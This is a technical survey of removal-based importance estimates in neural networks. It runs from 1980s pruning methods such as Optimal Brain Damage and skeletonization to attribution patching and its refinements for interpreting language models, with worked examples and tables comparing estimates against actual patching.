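Some similarities between the early and current methods are due to documented influence. Thimm and Fiesler name Sietsma and Dow as the source of the smallest-variance rule. Li and Janson adapted one of their circuit searches from a 2018 pruning method by Louizos and colleagues. The search gives each connection a gate that mixes the original activation with its replacement, as in the general estimate above.

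Other cases are only parallels, as far as the papers show. Mozer and Smolensky made their remark about biases without mentioning Sietsma and Dow. Li and Janson trace the replacements used inside language models to research on the importance of inputs. Their examples include zeroing pixels and words (2017), using averages (2013), and drawing values at random (the 1990s and Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests). They cite none of the pruning papers from 1988 to 1991, although Moody and Utans were already replacing inputs with averages in 1991.

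Li and Janson discuss more recent pruning research, including Network Slimming, which learns a multiplier for each channel. When a multiplier reaches zero, the channel's output becomes a constant that training has also adjusted to reduce the loss. They describe this procedure as similar to optimal ablation, but Network Slimming was designed to make networks smaller, and its developers did not use the constant to measure what the channel had contributed.

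## Tests of the estimates against actual removal

Researchers can check an estimated removal effect by removing the part and measuring the change. They did this for small networks in the 1990s and, from 2016, for image networks with thousands of parts. The estimates often put the parts in roughly the right order, but the accuracy of that order depended on the network and on details of the calculation. Experiments with retraining and with redundant parts also give reasons to doubt that the removal effect, even if estimated perfectly, is the right measure of how much a part matters.

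### Small networks

Reed and Marks tested Optimal Brain Damage's saliencies one weight at a time, by deleting each weight and plotting the rise in error against the weight's saliency. Their network had ten inputs, three hidden units and ten outputs, and had learned to reproduce inputs in which exactly one of the ten units was on. The small saliencies predicted the rise in error reasonably well. This test is more demanding than Le Cun and colleagues' comparison of totals, because errors on individual weights can cancel in a total. Their predicted and measured totals agreed for the first 30% of deletions.

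Reed and Marks found that after they had removed some of the weights, the saliencies matched the actual damage less closely, even when they retrained the network and recalculated the saliencies. Deleting some weights with small saliencies then did much more damage than deleting weights with larger ones. The most likely reason is that the early deletions remove the spare weights. Deleting one of the remaining weights changes the network more, and the parabola fits less well over a larger change.

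In 1991 Segee and Carter set each weight to zero in networks that had learned to fit a sine wave. They concluded that the size of a weight made a separate relevance score unnecessary. But a sine wave has only one input, so their test could not reveal the error seen in the cue salience problem, where an unimportant input got a fairly large weight because the inputs were correlated.

Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks*, give a theoretical reason why weight size can do so well. They consider a network with one hidden layer and a single output unit. Take a weight w from an input to a hidden unit whose own weight to the output is W. If the output unit has no squashing function, Optimal Brain Damage gives

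saliency of w = ½ × w² × W² × average of (slope of hidden unit² × input²)

Gorodkin and colleagues assume that the inputs all vary in the same way and that the trained weights are scattered randomly around zero. With many training examples, the average at the end is then nearly the same for every weight, so the ranking depends only on the product of w and W. A weight of 2 into a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 0.5 has a product of 1, while a weight of 1 into a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 3 has a product of 3 and so nine times the saliency. For the outgoing weights, the saliency is proportional to W², so ranking them by size gives the same order as Optimal Brain Damage.

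Experiments by Gorodkin and colleagues support the assumption about the weights, but the network had far more weights than it needed, with 481 parameters trained on 79 patterns. In a trimmed network, or one whose inputs differ in usefulness, the weights are less likely to look random. Gorodkin and colleagues deleted no weights, so they tested a shortcut for computing the saliency, not how accurately the saliency predicts the effect of deletion. They set the targets at 0.9 and −0.9 instead of 1 and −1 because saturation would have undermined the second-order estimate. An earlier quantitative study of Optimal Brain Damage by Gorodkin, Hansen and others (1993) bears more directly on accuracy, and Hassibi and colleagues cite it where they drop the terms above second order.

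### Comparisons of finished networks

Most other comparisons from the 1990s covered only the pruned networks. Thimm and Fiesler (1995), in *Evaluating Pruning Methods*, ran about 20,000 simulations on nine data sets. As in the previous section's comparison, removing the smallest weights or the connections with the smallest variance worked best. Skeletonization and Karnin's method often left networks at least twice as large. Average performance on new cases was about the same for all the methods.

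These networks had no hidden layers. Each connection led straight to an output unit, so there were no later layers whose effects a weight's size would fail to reflect. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about scoring hidden units, which was the original purpose of skeletonization. Averages also hid differences between runs. On one of the MONK's problems, the two better rules both left 46 connections on average, but the smallest network had 40 under one rule and 30 under the other.

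Finnoff, Hergert and Zimmermann, in *Extended Regularization Methods for Nonconvergent Model Selection*, compared deletion by weight size with Optimal Brain Damage in networks with ten hidden units. For each problem, they sorted the methods into ranked groups, with 1 as the best. On five problems without noise, deletion by weight size had an average rank of 2.2 and Optimal Brain Damage 2.6. On eleven noisy problems, the averages were 2.7 and 2.8, respectively.

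Early stopping could fully account for even these small differences. Finnoff and colleagues trained to convergence before using Optimal Brain Damage, as its derivation requires, but stopped training early when they deleted weights by size. On the problems without noise, early stopping without any pruning had an average rank of 3.8, against 5.2 for training the same network to convergence.

The comparison of Optimal Brain Surgeon with Optimal Brain Damage on a 64-weight network has a similar weakness. Hassibi and colleagues argued that Optimal Brain Damage must have ended with the higher training error because it deleted the wrong weights, since its network could retrain after each deletion. This would follow if retraining always reached the lowest possible error, but they allowed 60 epochs and reported that training to a minimum took prohibitively long. Tolstrup instead found that Optimal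 Brain Damage did better on a large network that finds protein-coding regions in DNA, removing more weights with less computation.

A pruning method's settings can affect its results as much as its estimate does. Thimm and Fiesler tested two advanced pruning techniques and found that the techniques' many adjustable parameters could easily cancel their benefits. Comparing finished networks therefore tests the estimate together with the stopping rule, the retraining and the settings.

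### Ranking feature maps by removal

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov and colleagues returned to measuring the effect of removal directly. They used VGG-16, an image network they had retrained to recognize 200 species of bird. It has 4,224 feature maps, each a grid of activations showing where in the image a particular pattern occurs. The researchers set each map to zero in turn and recorded the change in the loss. With nearly 6,000 training images, measuring every map on every image would take about 25 million forward passes. A first-order estimate for every map takes one forward and one backward pass per image.

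The typical map mattered less in later layers, but every layer contained some of the most important maps and some of the least important. A method that judges only whole layers would therefore miss large differences in importance within each layer.

Their first-order score multiplies activation by gradient, as skeletonization does, but takes the absolute value for each image before averaging over images, so that it doesn't vanish at a minimum. If the products for single images follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is

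σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

Suppose the products for two maps have signed averages of zero and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. The scores are 0.08 and 0.40, so the score measures how much a map's first-order effect varies from image to image. This argument doesn't guarantee that the variation follows the effect of removing the map, so Molchanov and colleagues tested whether it does.

They compared several scores with the measured effects, ignoring the sign of each effect. The table gives the rank correlations across all layers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The first four networks were trained to recognize everyday objects and then retrained on flowers or birds. The last network was still used for its original task, classifying photographs from the ImageNet collection.

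| Network and task | Weight size | Mean activation, normalized | Optimal Brain Damage | First-order score | First-order score, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

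Normalizing means dividing each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. This is necessary for the first-order score partly because that score averages over the positions in a map. If two maps have the same total effect but one has 100 positions and the other 10,000, the second map's raw score is a hundred times lower. Maps in early layers have many more positions than maps in late layers, so raw scores from different layers are not on the same scale.

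After normalization, the first-order score did best on all four retrained networks, but its accuracy varied by layer. In the VGG-16 trained on birds, its correlation with the measured effects of removal was 0.95 in the first layer and 0.54 in the eighth.

On the network still doing its original task, Optimal Brain Damage and plain weight size both did better than the first-order score. This is possibly because retraining on birds or flowers leaves behind maps that the new task doesn't need but whose weights are still large, which would make weight size misleading in the retrained networks but not in the original one. The results for Optimal Brain Damage also depend on the random draws the researchers used to approximate the curvatures. This approximation took 30 times as long to compute as the first-order score.

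Molchanov and colleagues then deleted maps in order of the measured effects, without retraining or measuring again. Accuracy held up better when they started with the maps whose removal changed the loss least in either direction than when they started with the maps whose removal lowered the loss, which they had expected to work best. Deleting any one of these harmful maps lowers the loss, but deleting many of them makes many large changes to the network, with an unpredictable combined effect. This counts against Mozer and Smolensky's practice of removing units with negative scores first, at least when many units are removed at once without retraining.

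### Correlations above 93%

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, improved the match by changing where they measured the slope. Most image networks by then used batch normalization, which rescales each feature map to a standard average and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. The researchers put a gate on each map just after this step. They scored each map by the square of the loss's slope with respect to its gate, and compared this score with the square of the measured change in loss.

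The position of the gate matters because normalization can cancel a small change made before it. Halving a map before normalization also halves its spread. If normalization divides by the spread of the current batch of images, the result is the same as before. The slope with respect to the gate is then zero, even though closing the gate completely would remove the map. In ResNet-18, a smaller test network, moving the gate from after normalization to before it lowered the rank correlation for the affected layers from 0.96 to 0.28.

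The table gives rank correlations for three networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | 2019 score, all layers | 2019 score, average within layers | 2016 score, all layers | Weight size, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.870 | 0.287 | 0.587 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.968 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.849 | 0.472 | 0.300 |

The claim that the estimates agree with actual removal to more than 93% comes from the figures across all layers. These are higher than the figures within layers because maps in different layers can differ greatly in importance, which makes them easier to rank. The lower accuracy applies when choosing between two maps in the same layer.

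Ordinary correlations, which reflect the sizes of the effects as well as their order, were 0.925 for ResNet-101, 0.798 for VGG11-BN and 0.967 for DenseNet-201. Molchanov and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that they can almost exactly predict the change in loss for every neuron in ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201. A correlation stays the same if every estimate is ten times too small, as the score for input A was in the cue salience problem, and a few very large effects can dominate it. Squaring also discards the sign, so the test does not show whether the score distinguishes harmful maps from useful ones.

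They offer a mathematical reason for the score's success. When the loss is the logarithm of a probability, statisticians call the average squared slope the Fisher information. If the network's probabilities are accurate, this equals the average curvature. Suppose the slope with respect to a gate is 0.5 on half of the images and −0.5 on the other half. The average slope is zero, but the average squared slope is 0.25, which suggests a curvature of about 0.25 and a rise in loss of about 0.125 if the gate closes. The squared slopes therefore provide some of the information that Optimal Brain Damage gets from second derivatives.

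Estimates can correlate well with the actual effects of removal and still lead to poor pruning. For ResNet-18, the squared Optimal Brain Damage estimates had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the squared effects, but the method pruned the network badly. Some curvatures in deep networks are negative, and the original method uses the signed estimates, so it deletes the feature maps with negative curvature first. The correlation did not reveal this problem because squaring the estimates removed their signs.

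Molchanov and colleagues also tested whether measuring parts one at a time is a good way to choose several to remove. In the first layer of a small network, which had 16 filters (the sets of weights that produce the feature maps), they tried every combination of deletions, including all 1,820 ways to remove four filters. When they removed only a few, the best combination was not much better than repeatedly deleting the filter whose removal did the least harm. In ResNet-18, however, the first measurements soon became inaccurate, and deleting feature maps in the order of their original removal effects worked clearly worse than measuring the effects again after each round.

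### Removal effects and retraining

People who prune a network usually retrain it, so they care about its final performance. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested whether the removal effect predicts this performance, using about 37,000 trained models. For each one, they removed a set of parts, measured the loss on the training data, retrained the network and measured its accuracy on new data.

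Feng and colleagues used the Kendall correlation between loss after pruning and final accuracy. It is the share of pairs of pruned networks that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A higher loss after pruning should go with a lower final accuracy, so the ideal value is −1. The researchers counted the removal effect as a valid guide if the correlation was below −0.2 and statistically significant.

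The estimate passed this test in a tiny digit-reading network when researchers removed a modest share of one layer. Each layer had ten filters, so they could try every combination, including all 252 ways to remove half of a layer.

| Share of layer removed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| 50% | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.24 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

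Removing half of two or three layers at once gave correlations between −0.01 and −0.26. The relation was also weaker in wider or deeper networks, and when harder images replaced the digits.

The correlation almost disappeared in larger networks, at 0.02 for ResNet56, 0.01 for VGG19 and 0.19 for ResNet18. The sample with the lowest loss after pruning was still better than most random choices in two of these networks, since only 25% of the samples for ResNet56 and 37% for ResNet18 ended up more accurate, compared with 71% for VGG19. Correlations also stayed weak, between −0.12 and 0.10, when Feng and colleagues pruned ResNet50 gradually, in five rounds with retraining between them.

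Their evidence is weaker for the two largest models. They tested only ten pruned versions of ViT-B/16, an image transformer, and the losses before retraining were all between 6.98 and 7.07. A network that gives each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability has a loss of 6.91, so pruning had made all ten versions worse than blind guessing, and the small differences between them probably don't reveal much. For TinyLLaVA-3.1B, a model that answers questions about images, they tested four pruned versions. In five of the six possible pairs, the version with the lower loss ended up worse, but all four final scores were within half a point of one another.

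Feng and colleagues could not try every combination in the larger networks, so they removed random halves of each layer. If a layer has 64 filters and ten of them are essential, a random half keeps all ten less than once in a thousand tries. Nearly all the samples therefore do serious damage. The results show that the loss is a poor way to choose among these damaged networks, but a pruning method would look for combinations with much lower losses, which hardly appear in the samples.

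Even with these limits, the study gives good reason not to assume that the part with the smallest removal effect is the best one to delete before retraining, because a part can contribute a lot to the present network and still be easy to replace. Feng and colleagues found that the loss became a much better predictor after a small fraction of the retraining, which suggests that early retraining shows which removals the network can recover from.

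This tests choices of what to remove before retraining. It does not test explanations of the original network, because retraining produces a different one. If removing a filter stops a network from recognizing spiders, the filter was involved in recognizing them, even if another filter could later learn to do so. Feng and colleagues say that removal effects remain a useful basis for methods without retraining, such as SparseGPT and ROSE.

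### Redundant parts

The removal effect can also be misleading when the network isn't retrained. In the simplest cases, two parts, A and B, are both on and turn an output on. In the AND case the output needs both, and in the OR case either is enough. The table shows how much removal changes the output.

| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Put A back after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
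| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the OR case, removing either part alone has no effect, so both look useless, although the output depends entirely on the pair. In the AND case, each part gets full credit, and the two effects add up to twice the total. When one part is put back into a network that has lost both, it looks useless in the AND case and fully responsible in the OR case.

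More accurate estimates would not fix this problem, because removal itself gives a misleading picture of the parts. The AND output can be written as A × B and the OR output as A + B − A × B. When both parts are 1, the slope for A is 1 for AND and 0 for OR, so the first-order estimates already match the removal effects exactly.

A cross term between the two parts captures the relation. For OR, it is −1, and adding it to the two slopes of zero correctly predicts that removing both parts will lower the output by 1. But VGG-16's 4,224 feature maps form about 8.9 million pairs, and testing them all would still miss a group of three parts that can each do the job alone.

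### Later layers that compensate

In the OR case both parts are active all the time. Language models also contain parts that change what they do when another part is missing, which researchers call self-repair. They can measure it by comparing a component's direct contribution to a logit with how much the logit drops when they remove the component. If a head contributes 2 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5.

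In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified a few attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output in the names task. When they removed these heads together, the difference between the logits of the two names fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, took over the copying. A researcher who relied on removal alone could easily have concluded that the original heads did not matter.

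McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers and found that later layers compensated even in models trained without dropout. The redundancy that dropout encourages therefore cannot be the whole cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text instead of a special task. They found self-repair throughout, but it was usually incomplete. It varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the model overcorrected. A fixed adjustment therefore could not recover a head's direct contribution from the effect of removing it.

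They traced part of the effect to the final normalization, whose denominator changes when a head is removed. This part can occur without a backup component. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, (4, 4), and a word's logit is the first entry divided by the root mean square of both. The root mean square is 4, so the logit is 1, and a head that wrote (3, 0) contributes 0.75 of it. Removing that head leaves (1, 4), whose root mean square is 2.92, so the logit falls to 0.34, a drop of 0.66 instead of 0.75.

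Another part came from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 2 to a logit and these neurons respond by subtracting 0.5, removing the head takes away both effects, and the logit falls by 1.5. The 1.5 arguably describes the head better than its direct contribution of 2 does, since the head's net effect on the logit was only 1.5 before it was removed.

A slope can reflect these two kinds of repair, because the normalization and the canceling neurons respond to small changes as well as large ones. It misses a backup that responds only to a large change. Suppose a head has an activation h of 1, and a backup produces 0.8 − h when h is below 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The output is the sum of the two. At h = 1 the backup produces nothing and its slope is zero, so the first-order estimate of the drop in output from removing the head is 1. The actual drop is 0.2, because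 the backup produces 0.8 once the head is removed.

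## Attribution patching: the same estimate in language models

Researchers who study a language model often care more about which parts produce a particular behavior than about which parts the model could lose. They usually test this with activation patching, in which they replace one activation in a run of the model with its value from a run on another input and measure how much the output changes.

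### A pair of sentences

Nanda explains the method with GPT-2 small and two sentences. The first, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", should end with "Mary". The second changes "John gave" to "Mary gave" and should end with "John". The measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which is positive for the first sentence and negative for the second. The researcher runs the model on the second sentence, replaces one activation with its value from the first, lets the later layers recompute, and records how much the logit difference increases.

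Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one layer and one word at a time. In the early layers, only patching the repeated name had an effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last word of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. Patching the words before the repeated name had no effect at any layer, because the two runs are identical up to that point.

The choice of sentence pair determines what the experiment can detect. Whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name works the same way in both sentences, so patching leaves it unchanged and the experiment isolates what makes the model predict one name over the other.

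The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Pasting an activation from the first sentence into the second tests whether it is enough to restore the answer "Mary", much like putting part A back after removing both parts in the previous section's AND and OR cases. Pasting from the second into the first tests whether the model needs that activation, like removing A alone.

### Two forward passes and one backward pass

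Each patch needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-word prompt takes 120,000 passes. Models have far more neurons than heads. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At a thousand forward passes a second, patching them all for one pair of prompts would take a month.

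Nanda's shortcut, attribution patching, runs the model once on each prompt and makes one backward pass from the logit difference on the second. If "clean" refers to the first sentence and "corrupted" to the second, then

estimated effect = Σ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × (slope of the logit difference with respect to that activation)

where the sum covers all the numbers in the activation. The slopes come from the corrupted run. This is the general first-order estimate for a gate that mixes an activation with a replacement value, with the replacement taken from another prompt. Suppose one entry of a head's output is 0.2 on the corrupted prompt and 1.0 on the clean one, and the slope is 1.5. That entry adds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the estimate. If the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one, the patch should cover a fifth of the distance.

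The three passes take about as much computation as four forward passes. Nanda calculates that this is a 30,000-fold reduction for the heads of GPT-2 XL. The estimates add up within a layer, so the estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, but they don't add up across layers because changing an early head also changes later ones.

The calculation has the same form as Mozer and Smolensky's relevance score, but researchers now apply it to a different quantity.

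| | Skeletonization | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Part | A unit | A head, neuron or other activation, often at one position |
| Replacement value | Zero | Its value on another prompt |
| Quantity that changes | Training error | A measure of one behavior, such as a logit difference |
| Data | The whole training set | One pair of prompts, or a set of pairs |

These changes remove one of the old difficulties, which was that the relevance score vanished at a minimum of the training error because the products for different training cases cancelled. Training does not bring a model to a minimum or maximum of the logit difference on a single sentence, so the estimates for one pair need not cancel. The slope of a logit difference at the output also stays the same however confident the model is.

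Nanda describes a simpler variant that needs only one prompt and multiplies each attention weight by its slope. This product, which is the same as the one in the relevance score except for its sign, estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. The variant quickly identified many of the important heads in the names task, but it can also pick out heads that help the model predict that a name comes next, because there is no second prompt to control for them.

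### The route from pruning

Kramár and colleagues credit the first-order expansion to Nanda and to two earlier papers on image networks. One is by Figurnov and colleagues (2016), who sped up networks by skipping redundant computations, and the other is Molchanov and colleagues' first paper on pruning. Molchanov and colleagues compared their score with Optimal Brain Damage, so the documented connections go back to 1989.

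It is less clear that the idea itself took this route. Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic, and the write-up's discussion of related work mentions no pruning paper. It covers earlier patching experiments and gradient-based attribution, including integrated gradients, and Nanda reports having found no earlier work that used gradients to approximate patching. Later researchers recognized the connection with pruning, but Nanda may well have arrived at the formula independently.

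Michel and colleagues' gates on attention heads are the closest link between the two fields. Their 2019 score is a first-order estimate of how much the training loss would change if a head's output were replaced with zero. They could delete the lowest-scoring heads, about 20% in a translation model and 40% in BERT, with no noticeable drop in performance. Their score becomes attribution patching for heads when zero is replaced with the head's output on another prompt, and the training loss with a logit difference.

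### Where a straight line fails in GPT-2

Nanda compared the estimates with actual patching on the names task. The estimates were good for head outputs, the quantities inside heads, and most whole layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer.

Normalization makes the residual stream a difficult case. Suppose the stream has two entries just before the output, one favoring "Mary" and the other "John". The stream is (0, 4) on the corrupted prompt and (4, 0) on the clean one. Dividing by the root mean square, which is 2.83 in both cases, gives a logit difference of −1.41 on the corrupted prompt and 1.41 on the clean one, so replacing the whole stream raises the logit difference by 2.83.

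The estimate is only half of this. At (0, 4), shrinking the second entry a little changes nothing, because normalization scales it back up, so its slope is zero. The first entry has a slope of 0.354, so the estimate is 4 × 0.354 = 1.41. Nanda suggests treating the denominator as a constant, which gives the second entry a slope of −0.354 and raises the estimate to the correct value, 2.83. This repair is exact here because the two streams have the same size, and it would be less accurate if the patch changed the size.

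A single head usually contributes only a small part of the stream, in a different direction from the rest, so normalization distorts its estimate much less. The first MLP layer has another problem, because in GPT-2 small it mostly refines the representation of the current word. Moving in a straight line from one word's representation to another's passes through values that correspond to no word, and Nanda suspects that slopes predict the effect of such a change poorly.

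### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched components in order of estimated effect and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. An overestimate wastes only one pass, but a component whose estimate is far too low may never get checked.

Attribution patching found the important components faster than patching in random order, patching in blocks, or patching random groups and comparing the averages. In one pair of prompts, the first asked for Barcelona's country and the second asked for Beijing's. The method was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated passages, so it doesn't seem to require carefully matched prompts.

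Many of the components it missed were queries and keys. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is a logistic function of its score relative to the others. Suppose this relative score is 6 on the prompt where the researcher takes the slope, and the patch lowers it to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the first-order estimate of the change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02.

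Kramár and colleagues' repair calculates this first step exactly. It combines the old keys with the new query, or the new key with the old queries, recomputes the attention weights, and uses a straight line only for the rest of the model:

estimated effect = Σ (actual change in attention weight) × (slope of the output measure with respect to that weight)

If the slope with respect to the weight is 2, the estimate in the example rises in size from 0.04 to 1.76. Applying the repair to all the queries and keys takes less computation in total than two forward passes.

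Mozer and Smolensky's squared error also had a slope that was too flat, but there the error function itself flattened, which affected every unit in the network. They switched to the absolute error, which changed the quantity being estimated. Saturated attention flattens the slope only for the queries and keys that feed it. The repair computes the true change across the flat region, so it still estimates the effect of the original patch.

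The older problem partly remains. Kramár and colleagues measured the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability. When a model gives that word a probability of 0.99, the slope with respect to its logit is only −0.01. On one prompt, this shrinks the estimates for all components together without changing their order. But in an average over many prompts, it gives more weight to those on which the model is unsure.

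### Effects that cancel

The estimate can also be far off when a component affects the output through several routes that nearly cancel. Suppose its direct effect is 5 and its indirect effect, through a later layer, is −4.5, so the true total is 0.5. If the straight-line approximation makes the indirect effect 10% too large, at −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. They recompute the estimate for each blocked layer, add up the absolute values, and divide by the number of layers minus one. In a 24-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect contributes 5 to the sum, blocking the component's own layer contributes 0, and blocking each of the other 22 contributes 0.05. The result is 6.1 / 23, or about 0.27, which is about five times the plain estimate. This score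 no longer estimates the effect of any particular patch, but it moves a component like this one far enough up the list for someone to check it.

For the attention components of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. Blocking layers helped mainly with neurons. Three of the most seriously missed neurons moved up sharply, and their direct effects were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two ratios are well above the median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect, which is what cancellation would produce. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect routes.

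The second repair takes one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. It also helps less over a set of prompts, because routes that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on the next. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both repairs for a single prompt pair. Over many pairs, they recommend only the attention repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

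They tested whether the estimates rank components in the right order, but present no evidence on how closely the estimates match the sizes of the actual effects. To check what the method has missed, they set aside the highest-ranked components, patch random subsets of the rest, and use the variation in the results to put an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect among the remaining components.

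### Connections and paths

Attribution patching also works for the connections between components. Each component's input is the sum of what earlier components added to the residual stream, so a researcher can replace one term of that sum for one receiving component and leave it unchanged for the others. The first-order estimate of the effect is the change in the sender's output times the slope with respect to the receiver's input. If each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections, including those from the word embeddings and to the output. Patching each one separately takes 32,491 forward passes, but the same three passes as before are enough to estimate all their effects.

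Syed and colleagues (2023) developed attribution patching into a method for finding circuits, called edge attribution patching. It agreed better with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand than did an automated search that patches connections one by one. Kramár and colleagues instead used actual patching effects as their standard, because these do not depend on researchers having found the right circuit.

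Hanna and colleagues (2024) replaced the single slope with an average over several points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses this version for all its circuits because it approximates patching more accurately. All the components move together along one path, so the whole model needs only a few extra passes. As with integrated gradients for inputs, the average over a shared path can differ from the effect of changing one component alone. Following a separate path for each component takes several passes per component, which Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for a model with eight billion parameters.

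### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching, introduced in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the activation difference but replaces the slope. It borrows rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. These rules change only the backward pass (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026), so relevance patching still takes three passes, as attribution patching does.

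One rule treats the normalization denominator as a constant, as Nanda had suggested. Another applies to activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. The rule treats that number as a constant. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84, and the rule uses a slope of 0.84 instead of the true slope of 1.08. This replaces the tangent at the current point with the line from the origin to that point.

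A third rule applies where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. If the quantities are 2 and 3, setting both to zero lowers their product by 6. A first-order estimate predicts a drop of 6 for each, or 12 in total, so the rule halves the credit.

The rules for activation functions and products are exact when the replacement is zero, but activation patching uses the value from another prompt. If a GELU input goes from 1 to −1, its output falls by 1.00. The tangent gives a fall of 2.17 and the rule gives 1.68, which is closer but still far off. The rule helps little when the input starts in a flat region. If the input goes from −2 to 2, the output rises by 2.00, while the tangent gives a change of −0.34 and the rule gives 0.09.

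The case for the method therefore depends on its results. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with actual patching on 100 pairs from the names task, in eight models. The table gives the correlations for five of those models.

| Model | MLPs: attribution | MLPs: relevance | Attention: attribution | Attention: relevance | Residual stream: attribution | Residual stream: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
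| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

Relevance patching had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching's correlation was already nearly perfect. Attribution patching's very low correlation for the MLPs of GPT-2 small fits Nanda's finding that it estimates the first MLP layer poorly but the others well, since one large error can greatly lower an ordinary correlation.

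Both methods did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. This is a reason for caution about the larger models that people now use, although one model of this size does not establish a trend. The comparison also uses only one task, with sentences that follow three templates.

Attribution patching can fail outside language models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with actual patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between the two methods' results was 0.089, which is not significantly different from zero. For one type of change to the input, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

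### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang add the second-order term to attribution patching, as Optimal Brain Damage did for weights. If δ is the difference between the two activations and H is the Hessian for that component, the corrected estimate is

slope × δ + ½ δᵀHδ

They calculate the last term by differentiating a second time in the direction of the patch. For large patches, they divide the path into several steps and add up the corrected estimates for each step. Their reliability score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means that the curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

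Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which detects repeated words, has the seventh-largest effect on the names task. Attribution patching underestimates this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use to flag suspect estimates. The correction moves it up to 12th.

The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

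| Model and task | First-order | One step with curvature | Five steps with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

For Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. The patches in this model are so large that the parabola overshoots, which can also happen when Optimal Brain Damage deletes a large weight. The correction hardly helped on factual questions. An exact average of the slope along the path would equal the true effect, so either five steps are far too few for these patches or something else makes the estimates differ from the measurements.

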